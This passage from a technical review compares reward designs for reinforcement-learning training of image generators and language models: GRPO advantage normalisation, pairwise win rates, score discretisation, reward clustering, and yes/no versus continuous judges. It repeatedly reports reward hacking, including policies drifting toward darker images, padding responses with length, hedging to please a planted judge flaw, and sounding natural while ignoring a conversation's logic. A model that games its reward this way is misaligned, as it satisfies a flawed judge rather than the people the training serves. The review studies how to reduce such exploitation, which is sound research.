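A small consistent bias can then decide every comparison. Suppose four images are equally good and the judge always picks the darker of any two. The darkest wins all three of its comparisons and gets +1.34, while the brightest loses all three and gets −1.34. These values are the same whether the judge's preference for darker images is strong or slight, as long as it is consistent.

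Even so, Wang and colleagues report that the control with converted scores had substantially less dark drift than the raw scores, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. The limit on outliers may explain the improvement, though they do not test this. If the darkest images had scored far above the rest of their groups, ranking would have reduced their advantages by up to about 40%.

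The benchmark gains, however, came mostly from switching to the pairwise judge. Converting the scores to win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, and the new judge raised it by another 5.14, about 88% of the total gain. On GenEval, the new judge accounted for about 74% of the gain. Compared with training on raw UnifiedReward scores, Pref-GRPO's largest improvements on UniGenBench were in rendering text, from 34.44 to 47.13, and in logical reasoning, from 32.05 to 44.09. In both areas, one would expect a judge that reasons about the image to help much more than re-ranking the old judge's scores.

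Wang and colleagues also tested how errors affect the method by reversing each comparison with a probability of 10%. The UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and the GenEval result from 70.53 to 70.12, both still above every pointwise run. But random reversals are a mild test, because they change an image's expected win rate from w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which leaves the expected order of the images unchanged. Reversing the same number of comparisons, but always in favour of the darker image, would have been much closer to a real blind spot.

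In another run, Wang and colleagues added a CLIP score to the pairwise reward. The images followed their prompts slightly better, with UniGenBench rising to 70.02, but the aesthetic score fell from 6.52 to 6.44. They saw no obvious reward hacking, so win rates may also help stabilise a reward that includes a pointwise score.

Comparing every pair raised the scoring time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, object to this extra time and point out that the method works only with judges that predict preferences. The control partly addresses both objections, since converting existing scores into win rates requires no extra calls to the judge and works with any numerical score.

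### Keeping the size of the gap

A more direct solution is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, a method for training language models. An image's advantage is then its score minus the group's average. The best image gets 0.003 in the first example and 0.3 in the second, so the advantages keep the difference in scale between the groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that makes GRPO optimise something different from Dr. GRPO.

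However, the size of an update now depends on the judge's scale. Multiplying every score by ten would make the updates roughly ten times larger, which can make training unstable. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch (all the scores from one training step). This puts the scores on a standard scale without making every group equally important. The table applies each method to the two example groups, treating them as one small batch.

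| Method | Scores 0.861, 0.862, 0.863, 0.866 | Scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| Round to one decimal place, then divide by the group's | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| Convert to win rates, then divide by the group's | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | −0.008, −0.004, 0, 0.011 | −0.75, −0.38, 0, 1.13 |

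Some widely used programs already work this way. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the batch, although papers usually print the formula with the group's. This could affect the Pref-GRPO experiments, in which Wang and colleagues trained their pointwise baselines with Flow-GRPO. Their formula uses the group's standard deviation, but if their code kept Flow-GRPO's version, groups whose scores were unusually close together would have had much less influence than their explanation implies.

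Dividing by the batch's standard deviation does not prevent reward hacking either. The Arena runs used this method, yet training on a preference model alone still did damage. The method only reduces the influence of groups whose scores vary less than usual. If a judge's scores vary little within every prompt, the batch's standard deviation is also small, and the updates remain large.

Sun and colleagues go further. They divide by the batch's standard deviation and also raise each score's distance from the group average, Δr, to a power greater than 1:

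A = sign(Δr) × |Δr|^(1+γ)

With γ = 1, a gap ten times as wide counts 100 times as much, so small gaps have almost no effect. The paper compared this method, called SLAS, with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators that divides by the group's standard deviation. Both methods used HPS-v2.1 and CLIP combined as the reward. The first two rows show GenEval results, and the last two show results from UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench.

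| Test | Untrained | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

On FLUX.1-dev, SLAS avoided most of the damage that DanceGRPO did and reached a higher HPS score, so it wasn't simply training less. Compared with no training, it was hardly better on GenEval and worse on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute the long-prompt result to the short prompts in their training data. Text rendering on short prompts fell from 37.64 to 28.16 with both methods. SLAS changes both the division and the shape of the advantage, and Sun and colleagues report no run that changes only the division, so these results can't show how much each change contributed.

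The size of the damage also depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues also trained the same generator on HPS and CLIP, and its GenEval result rose from 62.92 to 64.85 (on a scale of 0 to 100), whereas in Sun and colleagues' DanceGRPO run it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The two teams used different prompts and training programs, so comparing methods within one paper is much more reliable than comparing them across papers.

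He and colleagues report that removing the division alone eased reward hacking and improved results on measures not used in training, but was not enough. Their full method also applies a KL penalty to images that the training judge ranks much higher than two other judges do. This penalty is at odds with the assumption behind SLAS that a large lead over the group is a sign of real improvement. A successful exploit can also produce a large lead. If only one image in a group has "4:45" written on its clock face and the judge accepts the writing as the correct time, SLAS would reinforce that image especially strongly.

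The judge can also be allowed to call a tie, though most work on this concerns training the judge instead of the generator. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), annotators could label two edited images "same" if their quality was similar. *EditReward* (2025) found that two images tied overall can have opposite strengths, such as one following the instruction better and the other looking better. It turns each such pair into two training examples, one favouring each image.

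In generator training, a tie could count as half a win for each image, as it does in Ban and colleagues' evaluations. If every comparison in a group were a tie, every win rate would be 0.5 and the group would have no effect. But if five of the six comparisons in a group of four are ties and the judge wrongly picks a winner in the sixth, the win rates are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives the wrongly chosen image an advantage of 1.41, more than it would get for winning every comparison in a group without ties. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.17, compared with 0.5 for an image that wins all three of its comparisons.

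## When is a finer score information, and when is it noise?

A gap between two scores helps training only if it reflects a difference in quality. A judge with a fine scale gives almost any two images different scores, even if people would like them equally, and the scores alone don't show which gaps are real. Most of the research on telling real gaps from noise is on language models, where the judge scores text. The reasoning applies to any judge that outputs a continuous number, but the experimental results may not hold for images.

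### Telling outputs apart and leaving ties alone

A 2026 study of language-model judges, which proposes reducing their continuous scores to a few levels, begins by separating two abilities that a single accuracy figure mixes together. Let u be the true quality of an output and r the judge's score. The tolerance ε is the largest gap in score that still counts as no difference. Then, for two outputs a and b answering the same prompt:

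discriminative ability = P( r(a) − r(b) > ε, given that u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b) )

Discriminative ability is how often a better output gets a clearly higher score. Specificity is how often two equally good outputs get scores that differ by no more than the tolerance. A judge with low specificity is oversensitive, because it often scores equally good outputs differently.

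The study shows that ordinary accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how many test pairs differ in quality and how many are ties. If none of the pairs are ties, specificity has no weight, and a judge could reach 100% accuracy even if it always scored equally good outputs differently.

### A judge that always ranks correctly

The study's theory uses a simple model of a judge:

r = s × u + d + error

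Quality u is a whole number. The step s is the difference in score between adjacent quality levels, and d is an offset. Both s and d can vary from prompt to prompt. The error is uniformly distributed between −s/2 and +s/2.

In the MaurzTV logo example, with s = 1 and d = 0, level 1 might be badges with the name misspelled, level 2 badges with the right name but an unwanted starry sky, and level 3 badges with everything the user asked for. Level-2 badges score between 1.5 and 2.5, and level-3 badges between 2.5 and 3.5. The ranges touch but don't overlap, so a badge from a higher level always gets the higher score.

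With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this judge tells adjacent levels apart 99.5% of the time. It fails only when both scores land very close to the boundary between the levels, which has a probability of ε²/2, or 0.005. But it also scores two equally good badges from the same level more than 0.1 apart with a probability of (1 − ε)², or 0.81, so its specificity is only 19%.

A larger tolerance improves specificity at the cost of discriminative ability:

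| Tolerance, as a share of the step | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 95.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% |

Training doesn't normally apply a tolerance. GRPO uses every score gap within a group, however small. The study proves that, in this model, a continuous score with perfect discriminative ability must be oversensitive.

### Why the errors do not cancel

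Purely random errors would largely cancel over many groups, but a reward model is normally a fixed function, so it makes the same error on the same badge every time.

Similar badges also tend to get similar errors. Suppose gold lettering adds 0.3 to the score without making a badge better. That bonus recurs in every group where gold lettering appears, so training reinforces gold lettering, as it would darker images in the earlier example. The study's formulas treat errors as independent, which is good enough for counting how many pairs the judge separates but leaves out the shared errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

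Score gaps between equally good outputs can also train a language model to give less diverse correct responses, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. One part of the benchmark therefore checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

### A threshold has to fall between quality levels

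Discretisation replaces a fine score with one of a few levels. In the badge example, rounding each score to the nearest whole number does this and recovers the true level exactly. Equally good badges now get the same score, which removes the oversensitivity, and better badges still get higher scores.

This works because the thresholds, at 1.5 and 2.5, lie exactly between the levels. For a threshold τ that passes through a level whose scores are centred on c, the share of equally good pairs that it separates is:

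½ − 2 × ((τ − c) / s)²

This is zero at the edge of the level and one half at its centre. Even a small mistake in placing the threshold does significant harm. The table shows how the threshold affects both the level it cuts into and comparisons between that level and its neighbour across the original boundary.

| Distance of the threshold from the boundary | Equally good pairs separated | Adjacent levels told apart |
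|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 of a step | 18% | 90% |
| 0.25 of a step | 37.5% | 75% |
| 0.5 of a step (centre of the level) | 50% | 50% |

A badly placed threshold also enlarges some errors. When it runs through the centre of a level, two equally good images on opposite sides of it differ by half a step on average in their raw scores, but by a whole step after rounding.

No single set of thresholds is likely to suit every prompt, because s and d can change with the prompt. Suppose another prompt has the same step but scores half a point higher throughout. Its level-2 images then score between 2 and 3, and rounding to whole numbers splits them at 2.5, the middle of their range. Rounding, which worked perfectly for the logo, now gives different scores to half of all pairs of equally good images.

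Real errors don't have a hard limit of half a step either, so the study repeats its analysis with two quality levels and normally distributed errors. The judge is no longer perfect, and its quality depends on the size of the step compared with the standard deviation of the error. The study's formulas give these results at a tolerance of 0.1, with a threshold midway between the levels:

| Step ÷ standard deviation of the error | Score | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
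|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Raw | 89.8% | 11.2% |
| 2 | Two levels | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| 4 | Raw | 99.5% | 22.3% |
| 4 | Two levels | 95.5% | 95.6% |

The study proves that discretising raises the average of the two measures at any error size, for every tolerance smaller than a full step. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the judge becomes perfect. But the average gives both measures equal weight, and with the weaker judge in the table, discretising loses almost a fifth of the real differences while producing far fewer false ones. That would be a poor trade if real improvements are rare and training depends on catching them. The proof also uses a threshold exactly midway between the levels, and a developer usually doesn't know where that is.

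More fundamentally, the model also assumes that quality comes in steps. If people can see and value small differences in polish between two correct badges, some of what the model treats as error is information.

### Reward clustering

The study's practical method, reward clustering, looks for the levels separately in each group of outputs. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The reward model scores each output four times, with a random 2% of its internal signals switched off each time. This technique is known as Monte Carlo dropout. If an output's score changes a lot between passes, the model is probably unsure of it.
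2. For each pair of outputs, the program uses their scores and the variation between passes to estimate the probability that the true scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. It merges outputs into clusters, starting with the most similar. Every pair in a cluster must have a probability above a limit p*.
4. It orders the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

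Suppose four outputs score 20, 23, 28 and 31, each with a standard deviation of 2 between passes. For two of the judges, the study sets Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. The outputs scoring 20 and 23 have a 99% probability of being within 10 points, so they merge, as do those scoring 28 and 31. The two clusters can't merge, because the probability for 20 and 31 is only 36%, below p*. The rewards are therefore 1, 1, 2 and 2.

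The rule that every pair must pass prevents a chain of small gaps from joining very different outputs, but it also forces a boundary somewhere. In this example the boundary falls between 23 and 28, even though the method estimates a 96% probability that those two are within 10 points of each other. GRPO then gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

Dropout estimates a model's uncertainty, not its bias. A reward model could be very sure that gold lettering deserves an extra 0.3, and clustering would remove that bonus only if it were small compared with Δ. Increasing the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 changed the average of the two measures for one judge by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of Δ may matter more than the estimate of uncertainty. The researchers chose Δ and p* for each judge using just 13 handwritten prompts.

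### Results on questions with several right answers

The "Ties" part of *RewardBench 2* includes questions with more than one correct answer, which makes specificity directly measurable. The study treats all correct answers to a question as equally good, and all incorrect ones as equally bad. It rescales the scores for each question and sets the tolerance at 0.1, or roughly 10% of their spread. "Binary" in the table means splitting the answers to each question at their median score.

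| Judge | Method | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Raw | 99.2 | 42.4 |
| | Clustered | 97.4 | 52.5 |
| | Binary | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | Raw | 98.1 | 45.2 |
| | Clustered | 96.0 | 50.4 |
| | Binary | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| GRM | Raw | 97.0 | 41.4 |
| | Clustered | 82.6 | 78.5 |
| | Binary | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | Raw | 93.3 | 35.4 |
| | Clustered | 85.4 | 56.0 |
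| | Binary | 65.7 | 58.7 |

All four judges are good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones but poor at giving right answers the same score. Clustering improves specificity for all four. For the Skywork judges, it reduces discriminative ability only slightly, but about half of all equally good pairs still get different scores. For GRM, the gain in specificity and the loss of discriminative ability are both much larger.

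The median was a bad threshold in the binary results because it splits the answers in half, whatever their quality. If five of eight answers are correct, it puts at least one correct answer in the lower half. Two levels can therefore be much worse than several, even on questions where every answer is either right or wrong.

The study also averaged four dropout scores without clustering them. For Skywork V1, this gave a specificity of 42.2, compared with 42.4 for the raw score. One would expect this if most of the error is built into the judge rather than random from one pass to the next.

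Clustering has more mixed results on the benchmark's own measures. One of them counts a question as correct only if every right answer scores above every wrong one. Clustering lowered the share of correct questions from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM, because merging even one right answer with a wrong one fails the whole question. So whether clustering improves a judge depends on how much a missed difference matters compared with a false one.

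Benchmarks also predict training results poorly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the improvement with several versions of the reward models' ranking accuracy. None of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative.

### What discretising changes during training

To test training directly, the reward clustering researchers planted a flaw in their judges. They trained reward models mostly on pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, against these judges.

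When trained on the raw scores, the model at first got better at following instructions and then got worse. In the 20% version, it hedged more and more. Its answer to a riddle began as "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and later had "possibly" in sentence after sentence. With clustered scores, the model hedged much less, and by step 64 it had settled on a sensible answer that was unchanged at step 112.

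Clustering could help here because the judge rewarded hedging less than correctness. A hedged correct answer and a confident correct answer could therefore fall into the same cluster and get the same reward. If the planted preference had been strong enough to put them in different clusters, discretising would have turned it into a full step in reward. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version, possibly because it also removed much of the reward for correctness.

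The second experiment used the four real judges from the table above. The researchers trained the same language model with weak and strong KL penalties and tested it on instruction following and two sets of math problems. This gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores, each averaged over three training runs. Clustering was clearly better in 10, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

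The results on MATH, the harder set of mathematics problems, show more clearly where the benefit lies. The model scored 47.2 before training.

| Judge | Weak KL penalty, raw | Weak KL penalty, clustered | Strong KL penalty, raw | Strong KL penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
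| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores did the most harm. Even there, it mainly limited the loss, and the models trained with GRM under a weak penalty or with ArmoRM still scored below the untrained model. Where raw scores already worked, clustering made little difference or did worse. In one case the score dropped from 51.6 to 33.4, but the drop is not statistically significant, only because one of the three runs failed and made the spread between runs very large. The researchers attribute that failure to the model answering examples in the prompt instead of the question, which they say also happens with raw scores.

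The extra scoring passes and clustering made training about 15% slower. The researchers caution that discretising may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model can reach. All these training results come from one language model and one training method, GRPO.

### Yes/no rewards in conversation

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in a very different task, training a 32-billion-parameter language model to respond with empathy in conversation. One of their judges was WorldPM, a reward model that gives each response a single continuous score. After further training on their data, WorldPM picked the better response 98% of the time on a test set.

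It still failed quickly as a training reward. The responses grew longer within a few steps until they reached the maximum length, while the reward kept rising. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the judge's training data, in which the preferred responses were usually longer, so the judge had learned to give length far too much weight.

They then rewarded the probability that a response was better than a fixed reference answer, instead of the judge's raw score. This delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. When they replaced the probability with a yes/no reward for beating the reference, the results improved and reward hacking started even later, although it didn't disappear.

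Zhang and colleagues suggest that a yes/no reward fits the way people compare answers and is harder to exploit. A simpler explanation is that the continuous reward always leaves more to gain, since making a response even longer may raise its probability of winning from 0.90 to 0.95. Under the yes/no reward, a response that already beats the reference gains nothing from extra length. The threshold also isn't arbitrary here, because it marks whether a response beats a real answer.

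Another part of the project shows that a yes/no reward offers little protection when the judge has a large blind spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether a response sounded human, and it was right 91% of the time on a test set. But it saw only the response, not the conversation before it, and the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. A version of the judge that could see the conversation was usable, also with a yes/no reward.

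### The case for more spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn of the opposite problem. If a judge gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce, the policy has little to learn from. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores across the policy's outputs for a prompt.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If all gaps between scores become ten times smaller, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. The result holds regardless of the judge's accuracy, so training can still be very slow with a judge that ranks every output correctly if its scores lie close together.

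They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, and used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One of the reward models ranked every output correctly, but they had deliberately squeezed its scores together, to a variance of 0.111. The others had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and agreed with the true ranking on only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own outputs. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

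After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, although the perfect judge with squeezed scores strongly influences this figure. At first, training on one of the imperfect judges worked better than training on true quality directly, because that judge's scores were more spread out.

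This seems to count against discretising, since merging outputs into a few levels can remove much of the spread. But part of the conflict comes from the training method. In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by their spread. GRPO does divide by the spread, so groups with exactly equal scores are a more serious problem there than groups with a small spread.

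In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training language models on small budgets, Verma (2026) describes a routine failure in which a yes/no reward stays at zero because no output passes. Verma recommends checking the variance within groups and then giving partial credit. But the book also describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To fix hacking of rewards that combine several aims, Verma recommends making the reward depend on the answer being correct.

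### Where the spread comes from

The two positions are compatible once the variance is split by its source. In the badge model with a step of 1, the errors add 1/12, or about 0.083, to the variance of every group. The useful part depends on how much the images really differ:

| Group of 24 badges | Variance from quality | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 at level 2 and 12 at level 3 | 0.250 | 75% |
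| 23 at level 2 and 1 at level 3 | 0.040 | 32% |
| All at level 3 | 0 | 0% |

The same judge's scores are therefore mostly informative in the first group and only error in the third. As training succeeds, groups may become more like the third, and a fine score that was useful early on then becomes a source of reward hacking. Correct rounding removes the error from all three groups. The third group's scores then have no variance and give no signal, which is right because the judge can provide no further information about those badges.

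Razin and colleagues' results fit this account. The gain in true quality correlated more strongly with the average of reward variance and accuracy (0.94) than with variance alone. In another experiment, the judge with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. When training with an imperfect judge continued long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

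A yes/no reward can also get most of its variance from the wrong source. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) considers a reward that an output earns only by having both the right format and the right answer. If the two are independent, the share of the variance that reflects correctness is:

(1 − p_c) / (1 − p_f × p_c)

Here p_f is the probability of the right format and p_c the probability of the right answer. When 90% of answers are right but only half have the right format, the share is 18%, so the policy would mostly be learning about format. When 99% have the right format, the share rises to 92%, with no change in the number of score levels.

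This is also a reason to be cautious about increasing the variance on purpose. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) spreads the scores in each group further apart before GRPO computes the advantages, and uses Razin and colleagues' theorem to argue that this makes training faster. This is an improvement if the original gaps reflect quality, but if they come from the judge's errors, the policy could learn those errors faster.

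### When accurate partial credit slows learning

Even an error-free fine score can be a worse reward than a coarse one. Shang and colleagues show why with three kinds of output. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are fully correct and earn 1, 30% are half correct and earn 0.5, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.16. In Shang and colleagues' simplest model, the pull towards each kind of output is its probability multiplied by how far its reward is above the average. A fully correct output is 0.84 above the average and a half-correct one only 0.34, but half-correct outputs are 30 times as common, so the pull towards them is about 12 times as strong. The policy can then keep producing mostly half-correct outputs for a very long time.

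If half-correct outputs earn 0 instead, they fall below the average, so training makes them less likely and fully correct outputs more likely. Scoring half-correct outputs wrongly in this way has made training faster. Errors among outputs that score below the average also often do little harm, because the policy is already moving away from those outputs. A judge that gives different scores to two equally bad images is therefore less of a problem than one that gives different scores to two equally good ones.

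Shang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with prompts that imposed two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start of training, the model could end up meeting only that one with the partial-credit reward, but it learned to meet both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

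The pattern has exceptions. In some cases where one requirement was much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the yes/no reward. A yes/no reward can work only if the policy sometimes produces a fully correct output, and the rarer such outputs are, the more groups get no signal.

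## Do float scores make image judges easier to exploit than integers or yes/no answers?

The image experiments don't settle whether float scores are easier to exploit. In the most direct comparison so far, a generator trained on yes/no answers did better than one trained on continuous scores from the same judge. But that experiment measured how accurately the images matched their prompts and did not test for reward hacking.

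### Three score levels as a precaution

*AR-GRPO* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined float, yes/no and three-level scores in one reward and used GRPO to train LlamaGen, a family of small autoregressive generators. Of the four judges behind the reward, CLIP and HPSv2 score how well an image fits its prompt, MANIQA scores technical quality, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM, scores realism.

The VLM gets three sets of instructions. Under the first, it rates five things from 0 to 1, such as whether the object is the right one and whether the picture is clear, and adds up the ratings. Float numbers are explicitly allowed. The worked example is a picture of a one-eyed dog, which scores 3.5 out of 5. The dog loses a point for looking unreal and half a point for blur, but it gets full marks for having no missing parts and no defects. The judge learns from this example to overlook a missing eye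 on two of the five ratings.

With the other two sets of instructions, the judge answers yes/no questions about whether the image is AI-generated and whether it has any strange feature. Each "no" earns a point. Every image in training is AI-generated, so the generator can earn the point for the first question only when the judge is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues report no finding about the VLM's floats. They were concerned with reward hacking of CLIP and HPSv2, which both give continuous scores. To reduce it, they mapped each score to 0.5, 1 or 1.5 and added the result to the reward, but they also kept the original scores.

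Keeping the original scores alongside the three-level ones limits the protection. If every image in a group gets the same three-level score, that score cancels out, and only the small gaps between the original scores remain. If a cut-off falls between two images, the gap between them grows. For example, Yuan and colleagues multiply HPSv2 scores by five, which would increase the HPS lead of the flawed image of the shoes and chair from 0.0069 to about 0.035. A cut-off between the two images would raise that lead to about 0.535.

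They did not train a version without the three-level scores, so there is no controlled comparison. Reward hacking still occurred despite the precaution. Late in training, the reward kept rising while the generator got worse, so they evaluated earlier versions. HPSv2, MANIQA and the "strange feature" score rose clearly during training, while CLIP and the other two VLM scores stayed roughly level. One of those two VLM scores appears to be the float score. If so, the generator learned to raise a yes/no score but not the float score, though the reason may not be the format.

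Yuan and colleagues tested what happens without the VLM judge. The first four rows of the table show results for text prompts, and the last three show results for a smaller generator that receives only an object category.

| Measure | Untrained | Full reward | Without the VLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.306 | 0.324 | 0.260 |
| ImageReward | −1.784 | −0.712 | −0.683 |
| PickScore | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.770 |
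| UnifiedReward | 0.271 | 0.312 | 0.316 |
| Precision (how realistic the images are) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recall (how much of the real variety they cover) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| FID (distance from real images, lower is better) | 5.46 | 5.91 | 6.55 |

Without the VLM, the learned judges scored the images slightly higher, but the GenEval result fell below that of the untrained generator. This looks like exploitation that the VLM had been preventing, but removing either of the other two parts of the reward also put GenEval below the untrained result, at 0.225 and 0.254. Removing the VLM also removes the float score and both yes/no scores together, so this test can't isolate the effect of either format.

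### Ten yes/no answers against continuous scores

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly. Its judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, accepts images and writes a checklist for each prompt before scoring. It proposes up to ten criteria at a time, such as "exactly one white cat is present", and repeats this several times with the suggested topics in a different order. It then picks the ten most important criteria from the whole pool, with instructions to choose six or seven about matching the prompt and the rest about visual quality.

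During training, the judge checks each image against ten criteria, one at a time, and answers yes (1) or no (0) for each. The reward is the average of the ten answers, so it has eleven possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This makes it as fine-grained as a whole-number rating from 0 to 10.

In the comparison, Feng and colleagues let the judge give continuous scores instead. They used GRPO to train an autoregressive generator built on Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and tested it on GenEval. The table also shows the effect of changing the judge or the number of criteria.

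| Judge | Criteria | Score type | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | | | 76.24% |
| o4-mini | 10 | Continuous | 81.70% |
| o4-mini | 10 | Yes/no | 84.68% |
| o4-mini | 4 | Yes/no | 78.66% |
| o4-mini | 8 | Yes/no | 83.26% |
| o4-mini | 12 | Yes/no | 84.27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10 | Yes/no | 81.21% |

Yes/no answers beat continuous scores by almost three percentage points. More than half of that gap comes from one category, which tests whether each object has the right colour when the prompt names several. In that category, the result was 67.25% with continuous scores and 76.50% with yes/no answers. Most of the rest of the gap comes from counting. Continuous scores did better on the simpler colour tests, and Feng and colleagues suggest that these scores reward gradual improvements too small to change a "no" to a "yes".

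The partial-credit problem described earlier may explain the overall result. If the prompt asks for a red cup and a blue plate, an image with the colours swapped might get half the points on a continuous scale, and the generator could learn to produce such images instead of correct ones. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The other rows show that a coarser reward is not better in itself. Cutting the checklist from ten criteria to four reduced the reward from eleven levels to five and lowered the result by six points. The main reason is probably that a shorter checklist leaves out more of the prompt. The quality of the judge mattered about as much as the format, since yes/no answers from Qwen2.5-32B did slightly worse than continuous scores from o4-mini.

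GenEval measures accuracy, so a higher result doesn't show that the generator exploited its judge less. Training with continuous scores also raised the result by more than five points over the untrained generator, so it did not cause a collapse on this measure. Feng and colleagues give a single result for each version, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary between training runs.

Judges that give yes/no answers can still make large errors. In a human study, o4-mini's answers matched people's in 94.8% of cases, but it sometimes miscounted objects, such as overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles, especially in poor images. Feng and colleagues use this to explain why a weaker generator, built on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, got no better at counting: its counting score was 25.00% before training and 24.69% after. This explanation is incomplete, because the judge's answers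 did contain useful information about counts. When they used the same judge to pick the best four of eight images from the generator before this training, the counting score rose to 37.50%.

### Whole numbers with written meanings

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, with written instructions that define them. A 0 means complete failure, 1 to 3 a major defect, and 4 or 5 a partly right result with obvious errors. A 6 is a normal pass, 7 or 8 is clearly successful with minor defects, and 9 or 10 is exceptionally accurate.

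The judge is a VLM. It scores up to six aspects of how well the image matches the prompt and skips any that the prompt doesn't mention. It gives a separate score for technical quality. The training program divides every score by 10 and takes a weighted average of the six aspects. It then limits that average if an important aspect scores 3 or less:

| Aspect | Weight | Highest possible average if this aspect scores 3 or less |
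|---|---|---|
| Subjects and their number | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Layout and relations | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Actions and poses | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Scene and style | 0.10 | No limit |
| Text in the image | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The final reward is:

R = 0.7 × match with the prompt + 0.3 × technical quality

Suppose the MaurzTV badge is perfect except that the name is badly misspelled, so text scores 3. Layout and actions don't apply. The weighted average would be 0.82, but the limit reduces it to 0.50. If technical quality scores 8, the reward is 0.59, compared with 0.81 without the limit. A generator therefore can't easily make up for a misspelled name with a prettier badge.

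Style has the smallest weight and no limit. If a prompt specifies only some subjects, their attributes and a storybook style, a photorealistic image might score 10 for subjects and attributes but 2 for style. Ignoring the style would then lower the reward by only 0.08, while three extra points for technical quality would raise it by 0.09. If the judge gave photographic images those extra points, training could produce the same drift towards photographs that Ban and colleagues found. NVIDIA does not report whether this happened.

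The scores are whole numbers, but the reward changes in much smaller steps. For the badge, one extra point for scene and style raises the reward by about 0.007, roughly the same as HPS's mistaken lead in the earlier example. GRPO could make such a small gap count as much as a large one. NVIDIA's program reduces this risk by keeping a group of 32 images only if the best and worst match scores differ by at least 2 points out of 10. Otherwise, it tries another prompt. Small gaps still count in the groups it keeps, but each group also has a larger difference in match scores.

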